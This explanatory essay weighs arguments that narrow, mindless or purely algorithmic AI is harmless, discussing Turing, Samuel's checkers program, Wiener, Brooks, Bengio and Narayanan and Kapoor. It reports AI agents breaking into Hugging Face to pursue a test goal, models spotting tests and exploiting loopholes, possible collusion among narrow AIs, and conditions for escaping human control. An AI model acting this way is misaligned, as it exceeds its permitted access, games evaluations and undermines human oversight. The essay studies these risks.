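# Whether narrow or simulated AI can be judged harmless, and whether capability can generalise without understanding

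## The inference from limited AI to harmless AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, driving a car or finding a flaw in computer code. As the software has grown more powerful, researchers, companies and governments have argued about how dangerous it is or could become. One common reply to the worry points to something an AI system lacks. The system handles only one kind of task, or it has no mind, or it is nothing more than calculation, and a thing like that cannot do much harm. With N standing for whichever property seems reassuring, the reasoning runs:

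1. This system has property N.
2. Nothing with property N can do serious harm.
3. So this system is harmless.

"Harmless" here means unable to cause serious harm under the conditions in which people use or will use the system. The argument is logically valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. It depends mainly on the general premise that nothing with property N can do serious harm. People who make the argument tend to leave this premise unstated, and a single example of something with N that can do serious harm is enough to refute it.

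One argument that AI is harmless starts from the claim that it is narrow, meaning that a system is competent at one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot go beyond them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who holds that every further problem takes "the hard work of inventing and implementing yet another algorithm". Another argument starts from the claim that AI only simulates thought and has no mind. In *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a TechCentral.ie columnist writes that AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind", and so cannot decide to wipe out humanity. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that computers have no real beliefs or desires and therefore no motives to act on.

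The investor Marc Andreessen is the best-known recent proponent of the view that AI is "just an algorithm". In an essay covered by AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called AI "math – code – computers" and the idea that it might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Fortune (2023) highlighted his claim that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. The blogger wmbriggs adds in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence* that a computer is a collection of switches, different from an abacus only in degree, and that running the switches faster does not change what they are. As early as 1960, the computing pioneer Arthur Samuel argued that a program does only what people tell it to do.

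Of these properties, only narrowness directly limits what a system can do. Lacking a mind concerns what goes on inside the system, and being "just an algorithm" concerns what it consists of. Anyone who infers safety from either has to explain how it would make the system safe.

Academic work on such arguments is thin. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected many sceptical claims about AI risk and sorted them by the kind of mistake they think each one makes. Because they oppose these claims, their survey is more useful for finding arguments than for weighing them. They classify Bentley's claim as an argument that something is impossible, and the remark that humans write the algorithms as an argument that people will stay in control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined three popular arguments in more detail, premise by premise.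 The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The second is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, so people should work on those failings. The third is that people will have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans in nearly every field, could cause catastrophic harm. These arguments concern attention and control rather than the inference from a limitation to harmlessness, but the flaw that Swoboda and colleagues found in the argument from human failings also applies to that inference.

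### Programs, learned systems and agents

In the essay, published on the site of his firm a16z, Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other". He is right in the sense that AI is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. But in an ordinary program, such as one that calculates income tax, a programmer writes the rule that turns the input into the output. In a learned system, programmers write a training procedure that derives the rule from data or rewards.

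The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for governments, describes how this works in a neural network, the usual form of learned system today. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. When the network makes a mistake on a training example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. After enough examples, the weights encode a way of doing the task that nobody wrote down, and researchers still understand poorly how such models work inside.

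Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further to make it a useful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. It can be cheap, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model.

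An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective, usually with software tools. Developers make one by surrounding a model with software that gives it a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. The user states an objective in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and acts again with little supervision. The same model can therefore run in a chat window or in an agent without any change to its weights. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, thinks the extinction scenarios are nonsense. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but cannot bite, but that agents are different. Whether an AI is harmless therefore has to be judged for a system in its conditions of use, not for the model alone.

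By late 2026 the public argument centres on language models working as agents, which are not narrow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a system general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars as narrow. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an AI specialist at the University of Surrey names two specialised systems, WeatherNext 3, which forecasts the weather, and AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures.

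The border between narrow and general-purpose AI is less firm than these examples suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, a later system in the same family, as general-purpose because models trained to predict protein structure have also proved useful for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. By that reasoning, a system built for one purpose may not be narrow, so even the premise "this system has property N" can need checking.

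### Three routes to harm

An AI system can contribute to serious harm in at least three ways. Someone may use it to do harm (misuse). It may fail at something people rely on it for (accident). Or it may work well but steer towards an outcome that nobody responsible for it wanted (the wrong outcome). Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as one pathway and systems with goals contrary to human interests as another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers grounds for separating all three by asking whether anyone intends the harm and whether the system succeeds or fails. In misuse, a person intends the harm and needs the system to work well. In an accident, nobody intends the harm and the system fails. In the wrong outcome, nobody intends the harm, but the system works well.

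Swoboda and colleagues give an example of potential misuse. Researchers took a system for designing medicines and easily had it generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Flawed code and misleading medical advice are examples of accidents. An example of the wrong outcome comes from July 2026, when, according to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in pursuit of a goal in a test.

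Sceptics read that episode differently. The TechCentral.ie columnist calls it "a simulation of thought" copying hacker games, and blames very poor computer security. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) attributes such incidents to human handlers who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Both may well be right about the causes, but that doesn't make the agents harmless, because careless handlers and poor security are among the conditions in which people use these systems.

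A property of an AI system can rule out one of these routes to harm and leave the others open. If a thing without a mind cannot pursue anything, then a mindless system cannot pursue the wrong outcome. But a criminal can still use it, and it can still fail in a hospital, because neither requires the system to have a motive. The sceptics mostly grant this. The TechCentral.ie columnist mentions autonomous weapons and the easier design of weapons of mass destruction, but replies that the issue there is humans. The blogger wmbriggs allows that bad people can put computer models to evil use. These writers claim only that AI will not set out to destroy humanity of its own accord. That could be true of a very dangerous system, so it does not show that AI is harmless.

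An argument can shift in the same way between extinction and lesser harms. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose work the Los Angeles Times columnist relies on, studied extinction by nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They concluded that each would need human action and face large obstacles, though they could not rule extinction out. Harm can be serious while falling far short of extinction. The Surrey specialist, who does not believe in AI doom, expects that AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, banks and power networks could do extraordinary damage without threatening the species.

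The same author mentions WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In 2017 it spread out of control, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry was an algorithm written by people. It did one thing and had no mind, and nobody would say that it even simulated thought. If the premise "nothing with property N can do serious harm" covers every route to harm, WannaCry is a counterexample whether N is "narrow", "mindless" or "just an algorithm".

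A defender of the algorithm version can answer that WannaCry shows the danger of people, since people made and released it. Swoboda and colleagues considered the related premise that AI threatens humanity only where human failings play a part. They tried a counterexample in which researchers each act sensibly, but someone later combines their results into something dangerous. One can insist that the careless combining was a human failing too. By that standard, however, every harm from any technology goes back to a human failing, so the premise is true by definition and provides no information about AI. Similarly, "people wrote the algorithm" cannot be used to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones, because it is true of both.

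A more modest claim is still worth taking seriously, namely that some limitation of AI systems prevents harm by the wrong-outcome route in particular, or keeps the damage by every route small.

### Being harmless and being known to be harmless

A system can be harmless without anyone having good grounds for calling it harmless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They had not shown that the models would help. Some of the models may have been harmless in this respect, but the developers lacked the evidence to say so.

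Such evidence is hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. This helps explain the appeal of arguing from a property instead. If nothing with property N could do serious harm, showing that a system has N would be enough to clear it. Because that premise would replace testing, it needs strong support.

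Such judgements also go out of date. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, the same experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in came five months later. It fell short of loss of control in that sense, but the agents that carried it out were operating in a period the experts' evidence did not cover. By July, the experts' judgement about "current systems" was a judgement about older ones.

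The argument that an AI system is harmless because it is narrow applies only while the system stays narrow. If a developer fine-tunes it, connects it to tools or replaces it with a broader successor, the old verdict no longer holds. The argument that a system is harmless because it is just an algorithm would, if it worked, show that every future AI program is harmless, however capable. That is a much bolder claim than the comparison with a toaster suggests.

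### Capability without understanding

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers an argument that links limitation to safety. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote him calling current systems "idiot savants" and mocking the idea that a machine clever enough to re-engineer the human brain would still cause a disaster through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". For Pinker, intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. On this view, either a system understands the world, including what humans want, and will not blunder into catastrophe, or it lacks that understanding and is too inept to cause one.

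The first side's argument has a gap, because a system could register what people want and still pursue something else. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that a system's goals might have nothing to do with any ethical code. The opposing view matters more here. It holds that capability, meaning what a system can reliably get done by whatever method, may extend to new situations without deep understanding (a disputed word with several senses). If so, a lack of understanding would not confine a system to familiar situations or make it safe, and might even make it more dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy hold that a limited AI with no ethical code can still be destructive, perhaps more so than a general one. The Surrey specialist worries most about "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" with access to critical infrastructure, which may do harm because they lack the understanding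 to avoid it.

Neither source offers much evidence for this. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy assert it, and the Surrey specialist illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. The central question is an empirical one about generalisation, which means success on cases that a system did not meet in training. Systems commonly succeed on new cases that resemble the old ones. For example, a model trained on enough English romantic poetry can recognise unfamiliar poems in that style and write more of them. People disagree about whether success on cases different in kind requires understanding. If it does, and AI systems lack understanding, then Pinker's dilemma keeps some force against the wrong-outcome route, since a system pursuing a goal would falter once circumstances changed. The dilemma would have no force against accidents, because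 a system that copes only with the familiar could well cause one if it were running a power grid when something unfamiliar happened.

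## Mere mechanism: the claim that a program does only what it is told

The best-known early statement of the view that AI is "just an algorithm" comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The mathematician Alan Turing listed her remark among the objections to the idea that machines can think in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and his answer also bears on safety.

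Lovelace claimed less than later readers attributed to her. Turing noted that her sentence lacks the word "only", and adding it turns a description of what the Engine could do into a limit on what any machine could do. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark leaves room for a machine that learns, and thought she had seen no evidence of one. He added that Babbage's design was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital computer, so if even one digital computer can learn, the Engine could have learned too.

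Turing considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too hastily or not at all. He attributed the claim to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. To show how little a short program's output can reveal about it, he described one he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict the result for a new number from the earlier results. Someone who had the program could work out the result, but only by doing the same calculation as the machine.

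Turing argued that a computer can follow fixed rules and still change its rules by learning, which seems paradoxical. The rules for learning stay the same while the lesser rules they produce change, much as particular laws change under a lasting constitution. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

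### A checkers program that beat its author

Within a decade there was a working example. Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described in 1959 a program for an IBM computer that learned to play checkers (draughts). No computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. In the version that matters here, the score was a weighted sum:

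score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures one feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is that feature's weight. The program chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program.

Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used sixteen at a time. He did not supply the weights, or even specify whether a given feature was good or bad for the player. The program worked these out as follows:

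1. It stored the score that it had given to a position.
2. After the next moves, it looked ahead from the new position and calculated a fresh score, which was more trustworthy because it drew on a later stage of the game.
3. If the fresh score was higher, the old one had probably been too low. Features that had raised the old score then deserved more weight, and features that had lowered it deserved less. If the fresh score was lower, the reverse applied.
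4. For each feature, the program kept a running record of how well its contributions agreed with these corrections, and it set the weights from that record. From time to time it replaced a feature with a poor record by one from the reserve list.

For much of its training the program played against itself, as two players that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from settings that had stopped improving.

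Samuel found that the computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote the program in eight to ten hours of machine play. But after 28 games in one series, it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Experienced players also complained that it had no sustained strategy, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

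Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, treated such programs as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He put their training time at 10 to 20 hours and concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He argued that both their tactics and the weights behind their strategy could be quite unforeseen.

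Wiener disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People took this to mean that they could step in and change a machine's course at any time. Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they can build, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, when criticism would be too late.

Wiener also did not think that an off switch solves the problem. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Someone with a working switch may also lack the information to know when to use it. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production. By the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the stock of unsaleable bottles may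 have bankrupted him. In another example, a learning machine decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to train on war games because there would not be enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation.

Samuel answered in Science that September that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Near the end of his career, commenting on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981)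 called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid and his fears "largely unjustified".

On checkers, Samuel has the better case. He could lose a game to his program and still control it. He could halt the machine or restore its earlier settings by hand, and he had plenty of time to do so because it usually took about thirty seconds over a move. He also fixed its objective by making it always count a piece advantage as good. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of this one term would make the program learn "give-away" checkers, getting better at losing pieces. He could no longer foresee particular moves and weights. That counts as losing what Wiener called "completely effective control", but the phrase makes the loss sound more alarming than it was.

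Samuel's account of intentions has its own weakness, because the word "subsidiary" has to cover everything he did not know. In his first series of 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at one time or another. He discovered only by running the program that an opponent's bad play could mislead it, and that newly introduced features could become dominant on too little evidence. He then rewrote the procedure to correct both faults. The faulty behaviour was a consequence of his instructions, but he had neither wanted nor expected it.

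A footnote to Samuel's 1959 paper describes a fault he foresaw. The learning procedure adjusted the program's scoring to make earlier scores agree with later ones. A program could meet that requirement perfectly by scoring every position with something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but the scores would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage. Wiener's argument concerns cases where the programmer doesn't spot the problem, or spots it too late.

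Samuel's remark about genies also applies to only part of Wiener's argument. It counts against Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines with clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But the bottle factory needs no will to ruin its owner, because it does so by following his orders. In 1981 Samuel himself endorsed an earlier view of Wiener's, that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. He therefore accepted that machines can be dangerous, though he traced the danger to people.

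In 1981 Samuel responded to Wiener's fears by pointing out that computers had done a great deal of good and the disasters had not come. This was a weak test, because Wiener was worried about learning machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, and by Samuel's own account even the automatic factory was not yet fully a reality.

### The argument premise by premise

To get from "a program does only what people tell it" to "a program is harmless", one needs something like these premises:

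1. A program's outputs follow from its instructions and its input.
2. Whatever follows from the instructions and input, people put there.
3. Whatever people put there, they can foresee and stop before it does serious harm.

The claim about outputs is close to a definition of a computer. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Hardware faults are an exception, as Samuel allowed. Turing recommended giving a learning machine a random element, which makes its output depend on the random draws as well. Neither exception matters much here, because Wiener could accept that outputs follow from program and input without weakening his argument.

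The claim that a program contains only what people put there is ambiguous. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has, in a sense, written down every theorem, because the theorems follow from the axioms, but he may not know the theorems or recognise them. Samuel put the final weights into his program only in this sense. The program also learned from input he did not supply, such as its opponents' moves and games against itself, and an AI agent today takes in web pages and the results of its own earlier actions. If the claim means only that some person started the process, it is true but as uninformative as the claim that every harm goes back to a human failing.

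The safety conclusion assumes that people can foresee and stop what they have programmed a machine to do. This assumption can fail even when every output follows strictly from the program. People may not foresee the output because, as Turing argued, it takes work to find out what follows from a set of rules, and sometimes there is no quicker way than to run the program. They may also be unable to stop the machine in time because, as Wiener argued, it may act faster than they can learn what it is doing. Even a program that does not learn can escape its creators' control, as WannaCry did.

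A defender can make the more careful claim that people can foresee what a particular program will do, and stop it if necessary, when they are watching it and have enough time to intervene. That may well be true, as it was of Samuel's program. People predict and manage many things that they do not fully understand. A dog trainer knows little about neurons but still knows fairly well what the dog will do, and Turing himself expected a teacher to predict a learning machine to some extent. But the verdict of harmlessness then depends on the supervision, the time to intervene and the limited consequences of an error, rather than on the system being a program, and someone has to check all three for the system in question.

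### "It only predicts the next word"

The old argument has taken a new form with language models. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. During pre-training, the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that followed. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, or about 0.1 when p is 90 per cent and 4.6 when p is 1 per cent. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. When the model is in use, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

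Sceptics infer from this that nothing more interesting can be going on. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) quotes the ethicist David Leslie, who holds that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely they are to occur together. He concludes that the models lack even the basic capacity for meaning. Others conclude that a glorified autocomplete cannot plan and so cannot be dangerous.

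The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. Someone describes a system in low-level terms, sees no mention of reasoning or planning in the description, and concludes that the system does neither. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the same process can have correct descriptions at more than one level. Samuel's program did only add up weighted numbers and compare the totals, and by doing so it beat him at checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocks the same habit as "justaism", after the phrase "just a". He complains that people who call a model just a next-token predictor never ask what they themselves are just a case of. A brain is cells exchanging chemical and electrical signals, and nobody takes that as proof that people cannot plan. Turing wrote in 1950 that once people learn the method by which a machine does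 something, they tend to find the method "really rather base" and stop being impressed.

Pointing out the fallacy shows only that the low-level description leaves open whether language models can reason or plan, so evidence has to settle the question.

Some of that evidence concerns the gap between a training objective and what a model learns in order to meet it. Keller and Eisenmann argue that many critics wrongly assume that a simple objective produces simple processing. As a counterexample, they cite evolution, which rewards little more than survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The comparison shows at most that complicated behaviour can come from a simple objective. Studies of models' internal processing provide more direct evidence.

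One such study, which Keller and Eisenmann describe, examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept and traced how these patterns influenced one another. They found that the model first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The training objective rewards a high probability for "Austin" however the model arrives at it. A memorised phrase would have earned the same reward as the two-step route, just as a count of the squares would have satisfied Samuel's procedure. In learned systems of every kind, many different rules can fit the same training data. Researchers in the same line of work also found that a model writing verse picks candidate rhymes before it starts the new line. It still produces one token at a time, but at that moment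 part of its computation concerns a word several places ahead.

The tracing takes a lot of manual work and succeeds only on some prompts, so it shows what a model sometimes does, but not how typical that is. The results still refute the claim that a system trained on next-token prediction can only string together words that often occur together.

"Trained to predict the next word" is also an incomplete account of the models people use, because it leaves out the further training that turns a model into an assistant. This training uses examples of good responses or people's judgements of which answers are better. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but objects to treating it as a complete account of the system. The further training changes the same weights that hold the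 model's knowledge and skills, so the model still predicts tokens, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect the text it first learned from.

The software around the model also matters. In one comparison that Lin cites, access to retrieved documents raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about current facts by between 32.6 and 49 per cent. More important for safety, the software that turns a model into an agent runs the model's text as a command and adds the result to the text. Lin notes that predicting tokens in such a loop amounts to choosing actions. Even if the model only outputs text, the system can still do harm, because a command to delete a hospital's records is also text.

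### What a mechanical description does rule out

The deflationary side is still right about several things. If outputs follow from weights, software and input, then strange behaviour has a cause in one of them, and investigators can look for it there without supposing that the machine has a will of its own. Samuel's insistence on this was a useful corrective to talk of genies, and he was right that blame belongs to people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. The ruling settled who was liable, but only after the chatbot had misled the customer.

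Knowing the mechanism also corrects some popular beliefs about chatbots. The weights of a typical model stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a conversation in the way a person would. If it seems to remember a user from last week, the product has probably stored notes elsewhere and added them to the text the model reads. Likewise, when a model outputs "I want", it has produced a likely or well-rated continuation, which by itself is poor evidence of a desire. Lin goes further and holds that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness, a more contentious claim that the training objective alone cannot establish. The best-known argument on that side is John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing the language. It concerns whether such a system understands anything,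 not what it can do.

Lin rejects the view that language models are emerging minds, but also warns that dismissing them as parrots leads people to underestimate the risks from unreliability, misuse and scale. A system can pose all of these risks without understanding what its words mean.

How much a mechanical description rules out depends on how specific it is. Samuel's scoring formula, in its simplest form, was a weighted sum of features, which cannot express the fact that one feature matters only when another is present. Practice could not have overcome that limit, so he added features that combined two others. The program also could not invent a feature missing from his list. Both limits follow from how the program worked. Knowing only that something is a computer program rules out just what no program could do, because, as Turing pointed out, a digital computer with enough storage and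 speed can imitate any other. Samuel's checkers player was harmless for a more specific reason: it could only choose moves in a board game.

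## Narrowness: limited competence and unlimited effects

Samuel's checkers program was narrow in four ways. He built it for one game, it learned only from that game, it could do nothing else, and its output only moved pieces on a board. People who call an AI system narrow often mean only one of these and assume that the others are also true.

A system's competence, meaning the range of things it can reliably do, can be much broader than the purpose it was built for. For example, OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for research in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, a 2026 version combines specialised skill in that field with the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model.

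Narrow training data do not guarantee narrow competence either. AlphaFold 3 learned to predict protein structures and proved useful for other work. A general model fine-tuned on one subject remains general, and the fine-tuning can change its behaviour on many other subjects.

The reach of a system's effects is a separate matter. It covers everything the system's output can change, whether through equipment the system controls or through people who act on that output. A chess or Go program that beats every human player has almost no reach, because it only picks moves and the worst result is a lost game.

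A program that sends orders to a stock exchange may be just as narrow as the chess engine in purpose, data and competence, and much less skilful. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to American exchanges in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than 400 million dollars. A system that selects targets for a weapon, or one that proposes new molecules, can also be as narrow as a chess engine. These systems differ from the chess engine in what their output affects.

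Conversely, suppose someone takes a general-purpose model and passes on its output only when it is a legal chess move. The model could write computer code or give advice on poisons, but none of that would be passed on, so it can do about as much damage as the chess engine. Reach therefore affects harm directly, and the other kinds of narrowness matter only through their effect on reach.

A capable system may be able to extend its own reach. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face. A chess engine could not do this, however strong it became, because nothing it learns about chess helps it find a vulnerability in a computer network. This limit is the most promising basis for arguing that narrow systems are safe.

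### Tools without intent

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Machine learning had enabled computers to recognise a picture of a cat or predict the failure of a jet engine part, but in his view it had given them no intentions and no grasp of what their knowledge implied or when it applied. He argued that a malevolent AI would need an intent to do something, a deep understanding of human goals and behaviour, and hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre people. He expected each of these to be much harder than making a winged aircraft land on a branch, which engineers had managed only recently, after more than a century of flying machines.

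His main example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot. He said it may have more volition and intention than any other robot in the world. It finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and when its sensors pick up dirt, it circles the spot until the dirt is gone. Yet it does not know that humans exist, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

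The example supports Brooks's conclusion about malice, since a machine with no notion of people cannot wish them ill. But a heavier machine with the same limitation would be dangerous. A Roomba can safely treat a person as furniture because it is small, slows down near obstacles and has triply redundant sensors to keep it from falling down the stairs. A lorry that did not distinguish between a pedestrian and a cardboard box could easily kill someone. Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, made a factory robot called Baxter that stops and backs away when it hits a person. Baxter needs that feature because a lack of intent is not enough to make a robot safe.

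One of Brooks's supporting claims is also out of date. He wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a system with broad knowledge, such as IBM's question-answering program Watson, to a robot like the Roomba or Baxter, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. Eleven years later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described a general model connected to an automated laboratory run with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Such models can propose experiments, run them, learn from the results and decide what to do next. Engineers have joined broad knowledge to physical equipment far sooner than Brooks expected, although a laboratory is much more orderly than a living room and none of this shows that GPT-5 has intentions.

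### When a narrow agent might be safe

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is much more worried about AI than Brooks was, and he too sees some safety in narrowness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a system must have three properties to pose the danger of escaping human control:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
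- *Affordances* are the actions open to the system.
- *Goal-directedness* is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others.

All three properties come in degrees. A chess program counts as goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, but its knowledge and actions are limited to the board. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the properties would deal with most kinds of loss of control.

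A narrow agent has goals and can act, so its safety depends on limits to its intelligence. Developers can impose these by training it on a small dataset for one task, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training it to reproduce part of what the larger model does. Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate such agents safely if these limits make loss of control sufficiently unlikely. They also recommend restricting the agent's actions to its speciality, such as driving a car, and having a separate AI without goals check each action for possible harm. They warn that several narrow AIs could collude, in which case assessing each one alone would miss the danger.

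This is a more careful claim than "narrow systems are harmless". It depends on someone establishing that the limits are real, and it covers loss of control but not other harms. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest confining a narrow agent to a domain such as operating robotic equipment for drug discovery. That restriction might well prevent the agent from copying itself to other computers, but the agent could still make something toxic, because the equipment is designed to make chemicals. The researchers also accept that people could misuse Scientist AI, the goal-free system they want to build, to design biological weapons.

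With these qualifications, the argument from narrowness becomes:

1. To escape human control, a system has to overcome obstacles outside its task, such as computer security and people who want to switch it off.
2. A narrow system cannot do that.
3. So a narrow system can cause serious harm only through the power that people give it or the use that they make of it.
4. People can keep that power and that use within safe limits.

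The first two steps are plausible for a system that really is narrow and works alone, so the argument depends mainly on the last step.

### Power and who controls it

The most developed case for thinking that people can keep such limits is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents. They argue that analyses of AI's effects should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and not on intelligence. An AI system mostly gains power when people connect it to equipment or let its decisions take effect without review.

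Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue from narrowness, since they regard AI as a general-purpose technology, but their distinction explains why a chess engine can be superhuman and harmless. It also suggests safeguards that work however intelligent the system is. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires, a rule known as least privilege. They can also add fail-safes, and circuit breakers that halt a process when it crosses a set limit. A cap on the total value of orders could have stopped Knight Capital's program early, even though nobody at the firm had foreseen the fault.

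Slow adoption is also part of the case. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that rises in AI capability will take decades to affect society because there are so many bottlenecks in between. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system has to satisfy regulators and change how its staff work, which gives it time to notice problems.

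Criminals can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They therefore base their view of misuse on the balance between attack and defence. If defenders gain more from a new capability than attackers do, or if society invests in resilience, misuse will do less damage. They prefer strengthening defences and resilience to restricting models, partly because the techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match the best systems within months. That may be sound policy, but it means that a tool's makers do not control how much power its users get from it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, likens trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody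 can use for bad things, a comparison that also applies to narrow models.

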